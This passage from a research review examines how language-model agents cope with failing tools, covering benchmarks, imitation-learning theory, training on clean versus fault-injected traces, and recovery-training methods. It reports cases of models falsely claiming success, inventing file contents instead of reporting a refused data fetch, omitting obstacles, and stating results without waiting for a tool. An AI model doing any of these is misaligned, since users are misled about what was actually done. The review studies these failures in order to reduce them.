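The largest gap, in *ToolRobustBench*, comes from tasks with a single tool call, where the model has to find the right answer in a damaged output and cannot ask again. Some answers were also unrecoverable, as described above. Excluding all cases with missing evidence would raise the average from 45.5% to about 56%, still far below the 97.9% with working tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on altered outputs, scored 56.8% with those cases included.

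Tian and colleagues offer the best evidence on why models fail. The best model they tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the full set, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 41.0%. After the first failed call, models most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases, but the models that retried most did not consistently perform better or worse.

Five models then got another chance at tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short description of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The models could often recover once they were told what kind of fault they faced. A deployed model wouldn't get this help, because nobody would tell it that its answer was wrong or why.

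None of these benchmarks tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and the newest models they include are from the first half of 2026. Current models may well do better.

### Whether the model reports the failure

A model that can't complete a task can still tell the user so. *Beyond Perfect APIs* includes a case in which a user asks a model to text the last person who messaged them. The message tool returns an error, with a hint that a request for recent messages would work. The model instead looks up the contacts, picks John Hill because he is listed first, sends him a greeting and says the message was delivered. This is a false report of success, since the model never found out who had sent the last message.

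Woo and colleagues tested whether a coding agent would report a failure when it had to fetch data from a service that refused access and save a result. In six tasks each, Qwen3-8B wrote a result file in 33% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. The models had to invent the contents of these files because they had no data. When the software added a note saying that a retry wouldn't help and that the model should tell the user, both models reported the problem every time and wrote no files. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the change is large and the note is easy to add.

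More capable models aren't necessarily better at reporting obstacles. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, in two of its tests.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) scores ignoring a tool's output separately from fabricating one. A fault-injection layer makes this kind of scoring easier because it records every fault it causes. The tester can compare that record with the model's final message and count the faults that affected the result but that the message didn't mention.

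## Whether training on clean traces makes models fail when tools fail

In most published tests of the same model before and after training on clean traces, the model completes more tasks with faulty tools after training. But training sometimes makes the model worse at handling failures. In one case, fine-tuning a small model on clean examples cut its success rate after a runtime error from 37% to about 2%.

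### The argument from imitation learning

In imitation learning, such as supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, a program learns a task by copying an expert. The program copies imperfectly, and each mistake can put it in a situation the examples didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a task has T steps, and in the situations the expert would reach, the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, the copy is in familiar territory, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case, the copy gets that step and every later one wrong, which makes T − t + 1 wrong steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

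expected wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2

The total number of steps lost is on the order of εT². If ε is 1%, a 10-step task loses at most 0.55 steps on average, and a 40-step task at most 8.2.

This assumes that the copy never recovers. If it could always return to situations like those in its training examples within k steps, the loss would be at most ε × k × T. With k at 2, the 40-step task would lose at most 0.8 steps instead of 8.2. Long tasks therefore depend heavily on recovery, which error-free examples don't show.

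Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The learner attempts the task, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the process repeats. The loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided the expert could recover from a single mistake with limited additional loss. In a racing game, a driver trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track, while one trained with DAgger learned to stay on it.

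Some training methods for language models already resemble DAgger. In the distillation method that Kong and colleagues studied, a teacher scores traces that the student wrote. Reinforcement learning has no expert to copy, but the model does train on situations that its own actions led to.

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to tool use in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, warning that small models trained only on error-free traces "fail drastically when encountering real-world tool failures."

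### Why tool faults are a different case

The argument fits model-caused errors well. A model that sends a badly formatted date gets an error message that appears in no clean trace, and training on its own rollouts will expose it to many such messages. Tool faults don't depend on what the model does, so even a perfect copy of the teacher will encounter timeouts after deployment. DAgger can't prepare it for them if the tools never fail during training.

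If each call has a probability f of a tool fault, ε + f replaces ε in the formula. With ε at 1% and f at 5%, the worst case for a ten-step task rises from 0.55 wrong steps to 3.3. More training with working tools can reduce ε but not f.

For tool faults, though, the worst case is probably far too pessimistic, because errors such as timeouts aren't really new to the model. Pre-training text includes server logs, programming forums and documentation that explains what a 429 error means and what to do about it. A model may therefore know how to respond to a failure that none of its traces contained. Clean training could leave this knowledge intact, or it could teach the model to continue despite a failure, since every tool output in a clean trace can be relied on. The theory doesn't predict which of these happens.

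Testing only the trained model can't show whether clean traces caused a weakness, because the untrained model may have had it too. The right test measures the same model before and after clean training, each time with and without tool faults. Suppose an untrained model completes 40% of tasks with working tools and 30% with faults, and after training it completes 60% and 45%. The gap has widened from 10 points to 15, but the training did no harm, because the model completes more tasks under faults than before and its success rate with faults is still 75% of its rate with working tools. If its success rate with faults had fallen from 30% to 25%, the training would have made it worse at handling them.

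### Clean reinforcement learning, before and after

*Learning to Act under Noise* contains all four measurements. It mainly tests training with noise, which a later section covers. Its comparison models are Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, trained in synthetic environments with stable tools. The test tasks come from customer service (retail, airline and telecom), food delivery, in-store services and travel. Each cell below gives the score before and after training with GSPO, a relative of GRPO.

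| Model and domain | No noise (%) | With noise (%) | Share of success retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, retail | 35.31 → 46.49 | 24.12 → 31.80 | 68% → 68% |
| 8B, airline | 27.00 → 37.50 | 23.00 → 32.50 | 85% → 87% |
| 8B, telecom | 22.59 → 39.04 | 21.05 → 34.43 | 93% → 88% |
| 8B, delivery | 13.75 → 21.25 | 11.75 → 16.00 | 85% → 75% |
| 8B, in-store | 15.50 → 23.00 | 8.50 → 15.00 | 55% → 65% |
| 8B, travel | 1.75 → 4.50 | 0.75 → 2.75 | 43% → 61% |
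| 32B, retail | 49.12 → 58.55 | 31.14 → 37.72 | 63% → 64% |
| 32B, airline | 38.00 → 46.50 | 31.50 → 39.00 | 83% → 84% |
| 32B, telecom | 28.95 → 43.86 | 26.54 → 39.25 | 92% → 89% |
| 32B, delivery | 23.00 → 27.25 | 19.50 → 23.75 | 85% → 87% |
| 32B, in-store | 26.00 → 30.50 | 14.75 → 17.50 | 57% → 57% |
| 32B, travel | 7.00 → 9.00 | 5.50 → 7.50 | 79% → 83% |

Clean training raised the score under noise in all 12 rows, and also in every domain with GRPO and with DAPO, another variant of GRPO. The gap between clean and noisy scores widened in ten of the 12 rows and stayed the same in two. The share of the clean score retained under noise fell clearly in only three rows: telecom at both model sizes, and delivery for the smaller model. On retail tasks, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model's gap widened from 11.2 points to 14.7, but it retained 68% of its clean score both before and after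 training.

For the smaller model, the average gain from clean training falls from 9.3 percentage points without noise to 7.2 with it, but the relative gain is almost the same, at 48% and 49%. The paper describes the gains as shrinking substantially under noise, which fits the percentage-point figures but not the relative ones.

The models' behavior under noise also changed little. On retail tasks without noise, the 8-billion-parameter model made 7.1 tool calls per attempt before training and 7.4 after. With noise, it made 13.9 before and 13.7 after, so training on clean traces did not stop it from continuing to try when something went wrong.

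These results don't isolate tool faults, because the noise includes ambiguous, inconsistent and rambling users as well as failed, truncated and misleading tool outputs. Training could have made a model better with difficult users and worse with faulty tools, and the combined score wouldn't show this.

The training environments were also clean only in that the tools didn't malfunction. They follow the design of Tu and colleagues, in which tools reject invalid calls, so the models probably practiced reading error messages, though only about their own mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning on error-free traces would not have given them this practice.

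### Training on error-free examples

Ouyang and colleagues tested that harsher kind of clean training with agents that analyze satellite data by writing Python code to call specialist tools. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 100 traces for each of 12 tasks, then tested the models on 176 other tasks.

One set of traces was free of errors. People had checked the code, and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning to go with it. The other set contained a teacher model's successful attempts, including its mistakes and corrections. The researchers trained on the second set twice, once on the whole traces and once with the failed steps masked.

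| Training | 4B: tasks correct | 4B: turns that caused an error | 8B: tasks correct | 8B: turns that caused an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free traces | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Traces with errors | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Traces with errors masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Training on error-free traces made both models more accurate, but also made them cause more errors than before training. Training on traces with errors made them cause fewer, even without masking. This is good evidence for the imitation argument where the errors are the model's own. The accuracy figures for the smaller model are less convincing, since 33.5% and 37.5% differ by only seven tasks, compared with 17 for the larger model.

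Ouyang and colleagues conclude that models trained on error-free traces don't learn to recover. The error rate can't quite show this, because it counts the turns that caused errors, not the errors the model went on to fix. A higher rate could therefore mean worse recovery or worse code. Suppose a model makes a new error after 20% of its successful turns. If it corrects half of its errors on the next turn, about 29% of all turns will fail, and if it corrects only 15% of them, about 57% will. The rate would also be about 57% if the model still corrected half of its errors but made a new one after two-thirds of its successful turns.

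The two sets of traces also differ in how their reasoning was written. In the error-free set, a model wrote reasoning to fit code that people had already checked, while in the other set the teacher worked out its own solutions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning written in response to real outputs, rather than from the errors.

Results from a further stage of reinforcement learning fit the theory behind DAgger. GRPO trained the 4-billion-parameter model in the last row, which had already learned by imitation, on its own rollouts with a reward only for the final answer. The share of turns that caused an error fell from 31.6% to 10.3%, and accuracy rose to 58.5%. But these were coding errors, crashed tools and broken formatting rules on ordinary tasks. The comparison didn't include faults injected into correct calls, so it doesn't test the warning about real-world tool failures.

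Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) did inject faults in *PALADIN*. They mainly present a method that trains models on written recoveries, but they also compared four models before and after training on ToolBench, a large collection of successful tool-use traces.

On their own test set, the ToolBench versions recovered from more failures than the untrained models in three of four cases. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 21.8% to 49.2%, while Qwen2.5 14B got worse, from 37.7% to 33.5%. The trained versions also produced fewer false claims of success. For Gemma 3 12B, these claims followed 71% of failures before training and 32% afterward.

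This suggests that clean training can make a model more honest about failures as well as more capable. But a model that barely knows how to call a tool will fail with or without faults, so much of the improvement may be in general tool use. Vuddanti and colleagues don't report separate scores for working tools, which would show how much of it is. GPT-5 also both simulated the tools and graded the results. The ToolBench data may not have been entirely clean, since the pipeline for the main method cuts off ToolBench traces at their first failure before repairing them.

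### Runtime errors in AgentRobustBench

The most direct evidence on tool faults comes from Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*. They took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks, where the answer to each task is a single correct tool call, and altered them in 22 ways to make 3,522 more. They tested 21 models, mostly open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Of the four groups of alterations, typos and rewording lowered models' scores the least, by less than 5 points. Duplicate or similar tools usually lowered them by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. The 40-point drop is partly due to harsh scoring. In one task about the capital of Brazil, Zhou and colleagues added a tool called "cou_info.cap" and counted it as the only right answer, so a model that called "country_info.capital" got no credit.

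Only the runtime errors are tool faults. When the model makes its first call, the test software returns a fixed error message, such as a timeout, rate limit or server error, instead of the result. The model then gets one more turn, and the software scores only that turn, giving full credit for a correct call and none for giving up.

In one example, a user asks for a bank balance and provides an access token. The call times out, and a model trained on clean traces asks the user for the token again, although the token is still in the conversation. In the normal run, the same model makes the correct call but then writes that the balance is $1,000 without waiting for the tool's result. The software gives this run full marks because it checks only the call.

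Zhou and colleagues' results include nine pairs of a trained model and its untrained counterpart:

| Untrained model | Training | Working tools (%) | After a runtime error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ToolRL | 57.3 → 70.4 | 36.8 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ToolRL | 60.8 → 63.8 | 37.1 → 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ToolRL | 51.8 → 62.8 | 34.3 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 60.8 → 59.8 | 37.1 → 2.1 |
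| Qwen3-8B | LoopTool | 67.3 → 71.4 | 38.0 → 41.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | LoopTool | 75.4 → 77.9 | 37.7 → 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MUA-RL | 67.3 → 67.8 | 38.0 → 44.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | MUA-RL | 74.9 → 62.8 | 49.8 → 42.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | MUA-RL | 75.4 → 68.3 | 37.7 → 46.6 |

After training with ToolRL, all three models performed better when tools worked but worse after runtime errors. ToolRL is a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for choosing the right tool and parameters in fixed examples, so the models never had to respond to a live tool's output during training.

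MUA-RL trains models in whole conversations with a simulated user, where they must read tool outputs and continue. Two of its three models got better at handling runtime errors. The 14-billion-parameter model got worse, but it declined by a similar proportion with working tools, so the problem doesn't seem specific to errors. This pattern suggests that practice at continuing after a tool output helps even when the training isn't designed to teach recovery. However, nine pairs are too few to be sure, and the training methods differ in other ways.

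The supervised model, trained on a clean dataset of about 4,000 examples, did far worse than any other when tools failed. With working tools it was almost as accurate as its untrained counterpart, but it scored between 1% and 3.5% on each of the six kinds of runtime error. Zhou and colleagues describe its gap of 57.7 points as roughly twice that of any model trained with reinforcement learning, but it is about 1.5 times the largest of those gaps, 39.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter LoopTool model.

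The model may have collapsed so completely because it learned to always write a final answer after a tool output, and so never made a second call. It may also have produced text that the scoring software couldn't read as a call. We can't tell which from the score alone, and one fine-tuned model is not enough to show that supervised training on clean data generally has this effect. The models trained on ToolBench traces, for instance, mostly improved.

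The scoring also counts some sensible behavior as failure. One of the six messages says that the credentials are invalid or expired, yet the model gets credit only if it calls the tool again. Vuddanti and colleagues recommend stopping and reporting the problem when a key is invalid. Another message says that the provider's per-minute limit has been exceeded, and a model that suggests trying later gets no credit.

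These two errors account for about three-quarters of the decline in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score after training with ToolRL. On the other four errors, the trained model scored 44.1%, against 46.0% for the untrained model. Leaving out the same two errors makes little difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose score still falls from 39.2% to 34.8%. Clean training with ToolRL probably did some harm, but less than the overall gaps would imply.

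Larger models weren't reliably better at handling runtime errors. Untrained Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points to them, while Qwen3-8B lost 29.3. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the test, lost 27.6.

### Handling errors that training never showed

Zhou and colleagues tested whether varied training without runtime errors helps a model handle runtime errors. If it does, that would suggest a model can learn to handle a fault without seeing it in training. They used a method called ToolRL-DR, where DR stands for domain randomization, a technique from robotics. A robot trained in a simulator with many different textures, weights and levels of friction is more likely to cope with the real world, because the real world falls somewhere within the range it has seen.

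They repeated the ToolRL training of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but replaced its clean examples with altered ones. The alterations included typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no runtime errors. The model's gap on runtime errors still shrank from 31.5 points to 23.1, a reduction of about 27%. Training on half clean and half altered examples gave a gap of 23.2 points.

The new model gave up less often. Across 1,194 trials with runtime errors, the clean-trained model failed 380 times because it made no second call and 428 times because its second call was wrong. The new model failed about 240 and 462 times for the same reasons. It made 140 more second calls, most of which succeeded. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a more persistent habit of retrying.

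The 27% is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting point is the clean-trained model, whose gap was wider than the untrained model's. Before any of this training, the gap was 23.7 points, almost the same as the 23.1 that ToolRL-DR achieved. A breakdown by type of error shows where the new training added something and where it only avoided damage:

| Condition | Untrained | Clean ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
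|---|---|---|---|
| Working tools | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Invalid credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unreadable output | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Output with the wrong structure | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

For timeouts, rate limits and invalid credentials, ToolRL-DR did about as well as the untrained model, so it seems to have preserved an ability that clean training weakened. For the other three failure types, it did better than both the untrained model and clean ToolRL, beating the untrained model by up to 9.5 points. With 199 tasks per row, differences of a few points could be chance, but the overall improvement over clean ToolRL is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

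Both effects suggest that a model doesn't have to see a fault in training to handle it. Even without the additional training, the model responded correctly to more than half of the timeouts, presumably because of earlier training, and varied examples improved its handling of errors they didn't include. The problem with the clean examples may have been their lack of variety as much as their lack of faults.

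However, the test covers only the easiest kind of recovery, because one correct call is enough. Zhou and colleagues also tried a timeout that recurred on retries, up to three times. The clean-trained model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They report this result only for that model, so it isn't known whether the persistence from ToolRL-DR would help with a fault that lasts.

A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues compares transfer with direct practice. They trained one model on typos, rewording and duplicate tools, then tested it on unseen misleading names and descriptions. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for clean ToolRL. A model whose equally large training set also included misleading names and descriptions reached 30.3%. Transfer alone produced a little over a third of that model's gain over clean ToolRL. If the same is true of runtime errors, a developer who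 wants a model to handle them should still include them in its training.

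## Training on written examples of recovery

Collection pipelines filter out most tool faults, so developers who want to train a model on them usually have to create the examples. They deliberately break a trace and have a stronger model write a good response. Models trained this way recover from far more failures in their developers' own tests. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the training. A response that suits one tool can also cause harm with another.

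### Making a recovery example

The developer cuts a trace just after a tool call, replaces the tool's output with a failure, and hands the result to a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher writes a diagnosis and the next action. The developer runs or simulates that action, lets the teacher continue, and keeps the trace if it ends well. For the currency task, one example might look like this:

1. The model asks a rate service for the dollar-to-euro rate. The developer cuts the trace here, removes the original output of 0.92, and inserts a notice that the request timed out.
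2. The teacher writes that the request matches the tool's description and that reading a rate twice does no harm. It sends the same request again, which also times out.
3. The teacher writes that the service is probably down and asks a second rate service. This one returns a 403 error, because the account has no permission to use it.
4. The teacher writes that a retry won't change the permission and that no other tool returns rates. It answers: "I couldn't convert the 1,250 dollars. One rate service timed out twice and the other refused access. If you send me today's rate, I can finish."

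In this trace, the model retries the call, switches to a second service, and then stops and reports the failure. A checker that accepts only 1,150 euros would reject it. But the developer inserted the faults and knows that no tool could return a rate, so the check can require an answer that reports the failure and gives no amount in euros. The developer should also make two shorter traces from the same cut, one where the retry returns 0.92 and one where the second service does. Otherwise, the student may learn that retries never work.

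The teacher model should have only the information that the student will have. If the teacher's prompt includes the fact that the first service is permanently down, the teacher may switch after a single timeout and express more certainty than the timeout notice justifies. The student would then learn the same overconfidence.

Inserted failures may also differ from the ones the student encounters. *ReTerm* (2026), a method for agents that work in a computer terminal, therefore lets the student fail first. It then restores the terminal to the state the student left it in, and a stronger teacher inspects it, diagnoses the failure, repairs the work and verifies the result. The teacher has to deal with the student's half-finished work, which a failure inserted into a clean trace would not include. Four filtering steps left about 10,000 traces. During training, the student's failed attempt stays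 in the context, but the loss covers only the teacher's tokens.

### PALADIN

To make recovery examples, Vuddanti and colleagues started from ToolBench tasks, cut each trace at its first failed call, and had GPT-5 write the rest. They also injected failures such as timeouts, server errors and truncated data. This produced more than 50,000 traces. About 80% contain a failure, and the other 20% are clean so that the models don't forget ordinary tool use.

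GPT-5 worked from a dictionary of more than 55 failures with recommended responses, compiled from developer forums, software documentation and engineering blogs. Some typical entries are:

| Failure | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Malformed request (400) | Reread the documentation and correct the call |
| No permission (403) | Stop and report it, without retrying |
| Not found (404) | Check the address, then try another tool |
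| Too many requests (429) | Wait as long as the server asks, then retry |
| Server error (500) | Retry with growing pauses, and stop after three or four attempts |
| Unreadable output | Retry, then use a more lenient parser or another tool |

Most of this is standard engineering advice, but some of the longer scripts include steps that few agents have the tools to take, such as contacting support or synchronizing the system clock. Invented tool outputs then show these steps succeeding. A student model trained on such a script may learn to describe actions that no tool carries out.

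In the traces, GPT-5 put the tag "Recovery:" in front of each corrective step, and the training loss gives extra weight to the tokens that follow it:

loss = (loss on successful traces) + λ × (loss on tokens after a "Recovery:" tag)

Suppose the model's text in a trace has 300 tokens, 100 of them after the tag. With λ = 1, those 100 tokens count twice, and their share of the loss rises from about 33% to 50% if all tokens are equally hard to predict. The extra weight helps only if the tag is in the right place. In the paper's sample trace, the tag follows a successful Instagram profile lookup that returned an empty error field. The extra weight therefore goes to an ordinary next step, and the student is trained on an example that treats good data as something to recover from.

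When a tool returns an error at run time, the system also helps the trained model by finding the most similar failure in the dictionary and carrying out the recovery action stored with it. The table shows what share of the failures in the developers' own test set each model recovered from.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on ToolBench | Untrained, with a critic | PALADIN | PALADIN without retrieval |
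|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.75% | 32.76% | 76.34% | 89.68% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.68% | 33.48% | 81.74% | 94.67% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.87% | 51.37% | 89.91% | 96.08% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.83% | 49.2% | 63.44% | 79.77% | 48.6% |

### How much of the gain comes from training

PALADIN raised Gemma's recovery rate by 66 percentage points, but 28 of those points disappear without retrieval from the dictionary. Without retrieval, Llama does no better than the version trained on ToolBench's successful traces. Training on recoveries clearly helped the other three models, but the dictionary accounts for a large part of the full result.

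The critic column supports the same conclusion. Vuddanti and colleagues present it as CRITIC, an existing method in which a model uses tools to criticize its own output, but their version only approximates that method. After each call, a second model looks for errors, and the agent has a fixed 70% chance of being able to look up the recommended recovery actions. This comes close to testing retrieval without any recovery training, and it beats PALADIN without retrieval for all four models. PALADIN with retrieval still does better, but the cases in which the critic agent got no recommendations could account for the whole difference.

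GPT-5 also had too many roles in the experiment. It wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. A model trained on GPT-5's recoveries has in effect learned what earns a high grade, so it may score well for following the expected steps even where a real tool would have responded differently. The 66-point improvement is probably too large to come only from the grading, but its true size is uncertain.

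The paper also contains reporting errors. It describes the increase from 32.76% to 89.68% as "+57% relative", but the increase is 57 percentage points, or 174% relative. Gemma's task success with PALADIN is 87.4% in the text and 78.38% in the main table, so retrieval adds either 30 or 21 points to task success. The results are for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, but the training details list one with 27 billion.

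Advice at run time is also less reliable outside this simulation. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026; not the author of *ReliabilityBench*) tested it on agents working in a real installation of GitLab, a system for managing code. Compared with a neutral reminder, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 points in three comparisons, but the last two are inconclusive because some results are missing. On six further tasks, agents succeeded in 161 of 192 runs with a revised version of the advice, against 142 with neutral feedback. The revised advice helped GPT-4o mini, while the stronger models in the test already completed the recoverable cases without it.

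### Turning failed calls into exercises

Two other methods focus on failed calls. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, built a dataset called Tool-Reflection-Bench by breaking correct calls in four ways: making a call too early, repeating it, leaving out a call that a later one depended on, or corrupting the arguments. A language model wrote the resulting error message, then compared the broken call with the correct one and wrote a short diagnosis, which human annotators edited. The corrected call came directly from the original trace.

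In one example, a user wants flights, hotel rooms and airport transfers for a business trip to Miami. The agent tries to arrange the transfers first, and the tool rejects the call because the hotel isn't booked yet. The diagnosis is that the hotel has to be booked first, and the agent continues in the right order.

Su and colleagues trained on about 5,000 examples with reinforcement learning. The reward compares the model's diagnosis with the reference for similarity in meaning and checks that its calls match the reference exactly. On about 1,000 test examples, Llama-3.1-8B repaired the following shares:

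| Method | One attempt | Within three attempts | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.7% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Instructions in the prompt only | 1.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.2% | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 20.5% | 26.4% |

Reinforcement learning did best, but the trained model still failed on 95% of its first attempts. The highest first-attempt success rate was 14.9%, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the three trained models improved by 2.0 to 4.5 points. Su and colleagues report these gains as 28% to 39%, which is their size relative to low starting scores.

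In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use mistakes the model makes during training instead of scripted ones. They argue that a fixed set of errors soon goes out of date because the model stops making some of them and starts making others.

Fission-GRPO also helps when every rollout in a group fails, which gives GRPO no training signal. Suppose all eight rollouts fail because the model sends a rate tool the date "3 March." Fission-GRPO takes a failed rollout, adds an error message about the date format, and has the model continue from there eight times. If four of these continuations succeed, they have an advantage of +1 and the other four have −1, which provides a training signal. Fission-GRPO uses the most recent failures first, since they best reflect what the model currently gets wrong.

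The error messages come from a simulator, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples written by Claude Sonnet 4. The simulator is given both the failed call and the correct one, and must explain the problem without revealing the answer. Two annotators judged that 96% of 100 sampled messages met this requirement. But the paper's example of a message that reveals nothing says that a parameter "expects value OPEN", which is the correct value. Some real tools return equally specific errors, but a model that always gets such hints in training may struggle with tools that return only "bad request".

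An ablation replaced the simulated messages with one generic message for every error. Scores are again for multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, in a newer version:

| Qwen3 model | GRPO | Corrections with a generic message | Corrections with simulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
| 4B | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| 8B | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

Practice at continuing after a failure accounts for between a fifth and a third of the gain, and the specific messages account for the rest. More training doesn't fully explain the improvement, because when both methods had 432 updates, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.75% with Fission-GRPO and 41.75% with GRPO. Its success rate after at least one error was on average 5.7 points higher with Fission-GRPO than with GRPO. In one test task, the model moved a log file and then couldn't find it. The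 GRPO version guessed a path and then invented a parameter, while the Fission-GRPO version searched for the file and used the path it found.

Both methods mainly teach a model to repair its own errors. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their examples don't cover partial outages or noisy tool outputs. In Fission-GRPO, an error message always follows an incorrect call, so the model is always taught to change the call, even though a timeout may need only a retry. Neither method was tested on injected tool faults, so it isn't known whether the training makes models too quick to rewrite a correct call.

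### When a learned recovery does harm

If the inserted failure is the model's fault, the student may learn the mistake along with the correction unless the developer masks the failed step in the loss, as *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) does. PALADIN's categories of failure include invented arguments and calls to tools that don't exist, but its loss formula doesn't mask the failed steps.

If a payment to a supplier goes through but the request times out, a retry pays the supplier twice. PALADIN's dictionary describes timeouts as usually transient and recommends retrying, which is good advice for looking up an exchange rate but not for making a payment. Simulated tools can hide this danger. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let a tool act only if it doesn't return an explicit error, so a retry after a timeout can never duplicate an action. They describe this as a simplification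 and warn that training for persistence could lead to excessive retrying on real services.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which studies duplicate actions by agents, gives rules that a teacher could follow instead. Before repeating anything that creates, sends or charges, the model should check whether the first attempt took effect. If it can't find out, it should tell a person that the outcome is uncertain. The check can give a wrong answer, because some systems take time to show a change. One tool in the study publishes posts that may not appear in a search for up to three minutes. A model that searches too soon will conclude that the post failed and publish it again.

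Some services also accept an idempotency key, a label that the model attaches to a request. Retrying with the same key is safe because the server carries out the request only once. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that a model's use of these keys can depend on irrelevant wording. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

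Liu and colleagues score a decision by replaying it in every hidden situation that fits what the model has seen. A developer could make training examples the same way. For example, two traces would contain the same timeout, but the payment would have gone through in only one. The teacher would look up recent payments in both and pay again only where the first payment is missing. The developer could also build this check into the surrounding software. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that this significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested while task success stayed high.

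The opposite problem is checking too much. A student model may learn to do this when 80% of its training traces contain failures, because tools fail far less often in use. In a test by Chen and colleagues, adding recovery guidance to the prompt increased token use by 17% on tasks with working tools, while the success rate hardly changed. A trained habit of checking would increase token use in a similar way. Adding more traces without failures should help, especially ones in which a tool's output looks odd but is correct.

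Scripts can also wrongly teach a model that repeating a call is always a mistake. When Su and colleagues make an agent repeat a call, the example treats the repetition as an error the agent has to correct. But *Trajectory2Gym* points out that a second read can return new information if something has changed since the first.

### The injector's wording and unseen failures

If every inserted timeout reads "Error: request timed out after 30s", the student may learn to respond to that sentence rather than to timeouts in general. Real software reports failures in many ways. Among the agent frameworks that Woo and colleagues list, Google's can retry a failed tool up to three times and add advice for the model, OpenAI's turns the failure into a message that the developer can customize, and Claude Code lets the developer attach extra context. Training examples should vary both the wording and the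 position of error messages, since position alone can change what a model does next.

Vuddanti and colleagues tested PALADIN on errors that were not in its dictionary. Recovery fell by 2.5 to 3.3 points for three models and by 8.2 points for Llama. On average, the models kept 95.2% of their original recovery rate, which the paper's abstract reports as a result for unseen tools rather than unseen errors. Most of the remaining failures involved authentication or results spread over several pages, where the correct response depends on the tool.

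This is encouraging, but an error can be missing from the dictionary and still be familiar. A model should respond to a message that "an upstream service is temporarily unavailable" in the same way as to the 503 error, which is in the dictionary. GPT-5 also simulated the tools in this test, so the style of the outputs probably changed little. A harder test would leave a whole category of errors out of training. For example, a developer could train a model on timeouts and permission errors, then test it on renamed parameters, using error messages recorded from real servers.

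## Reinforcement learning with tools that fail

Written examples show a model one good response to each fault. In reinforcement learning, the model encounters faults in its own rollouts, tries different responses, and receives a reward when it completes the task correctly, so nobody has to write the recovery in advance. But faults also make success rarer, and a model that rarely succeeds has little to learn from.

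### The procedure

Most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. The model attempts the same task many times, as in ordinary GRPO.
2. In some of the attempts, a layer of code between the model and its tools replaces or alters some of the tool outputs.
3. The developer makes sure that the task is still solvable despite the faults. Otherwise every faulty attempt fails, whatever the model does.
4. A checker scores the final result. There is usually no separate reward for retrying or switching tools.
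5. Once the model does nearly as well with faults as without, the training program makes the faults more frequent or more severe.

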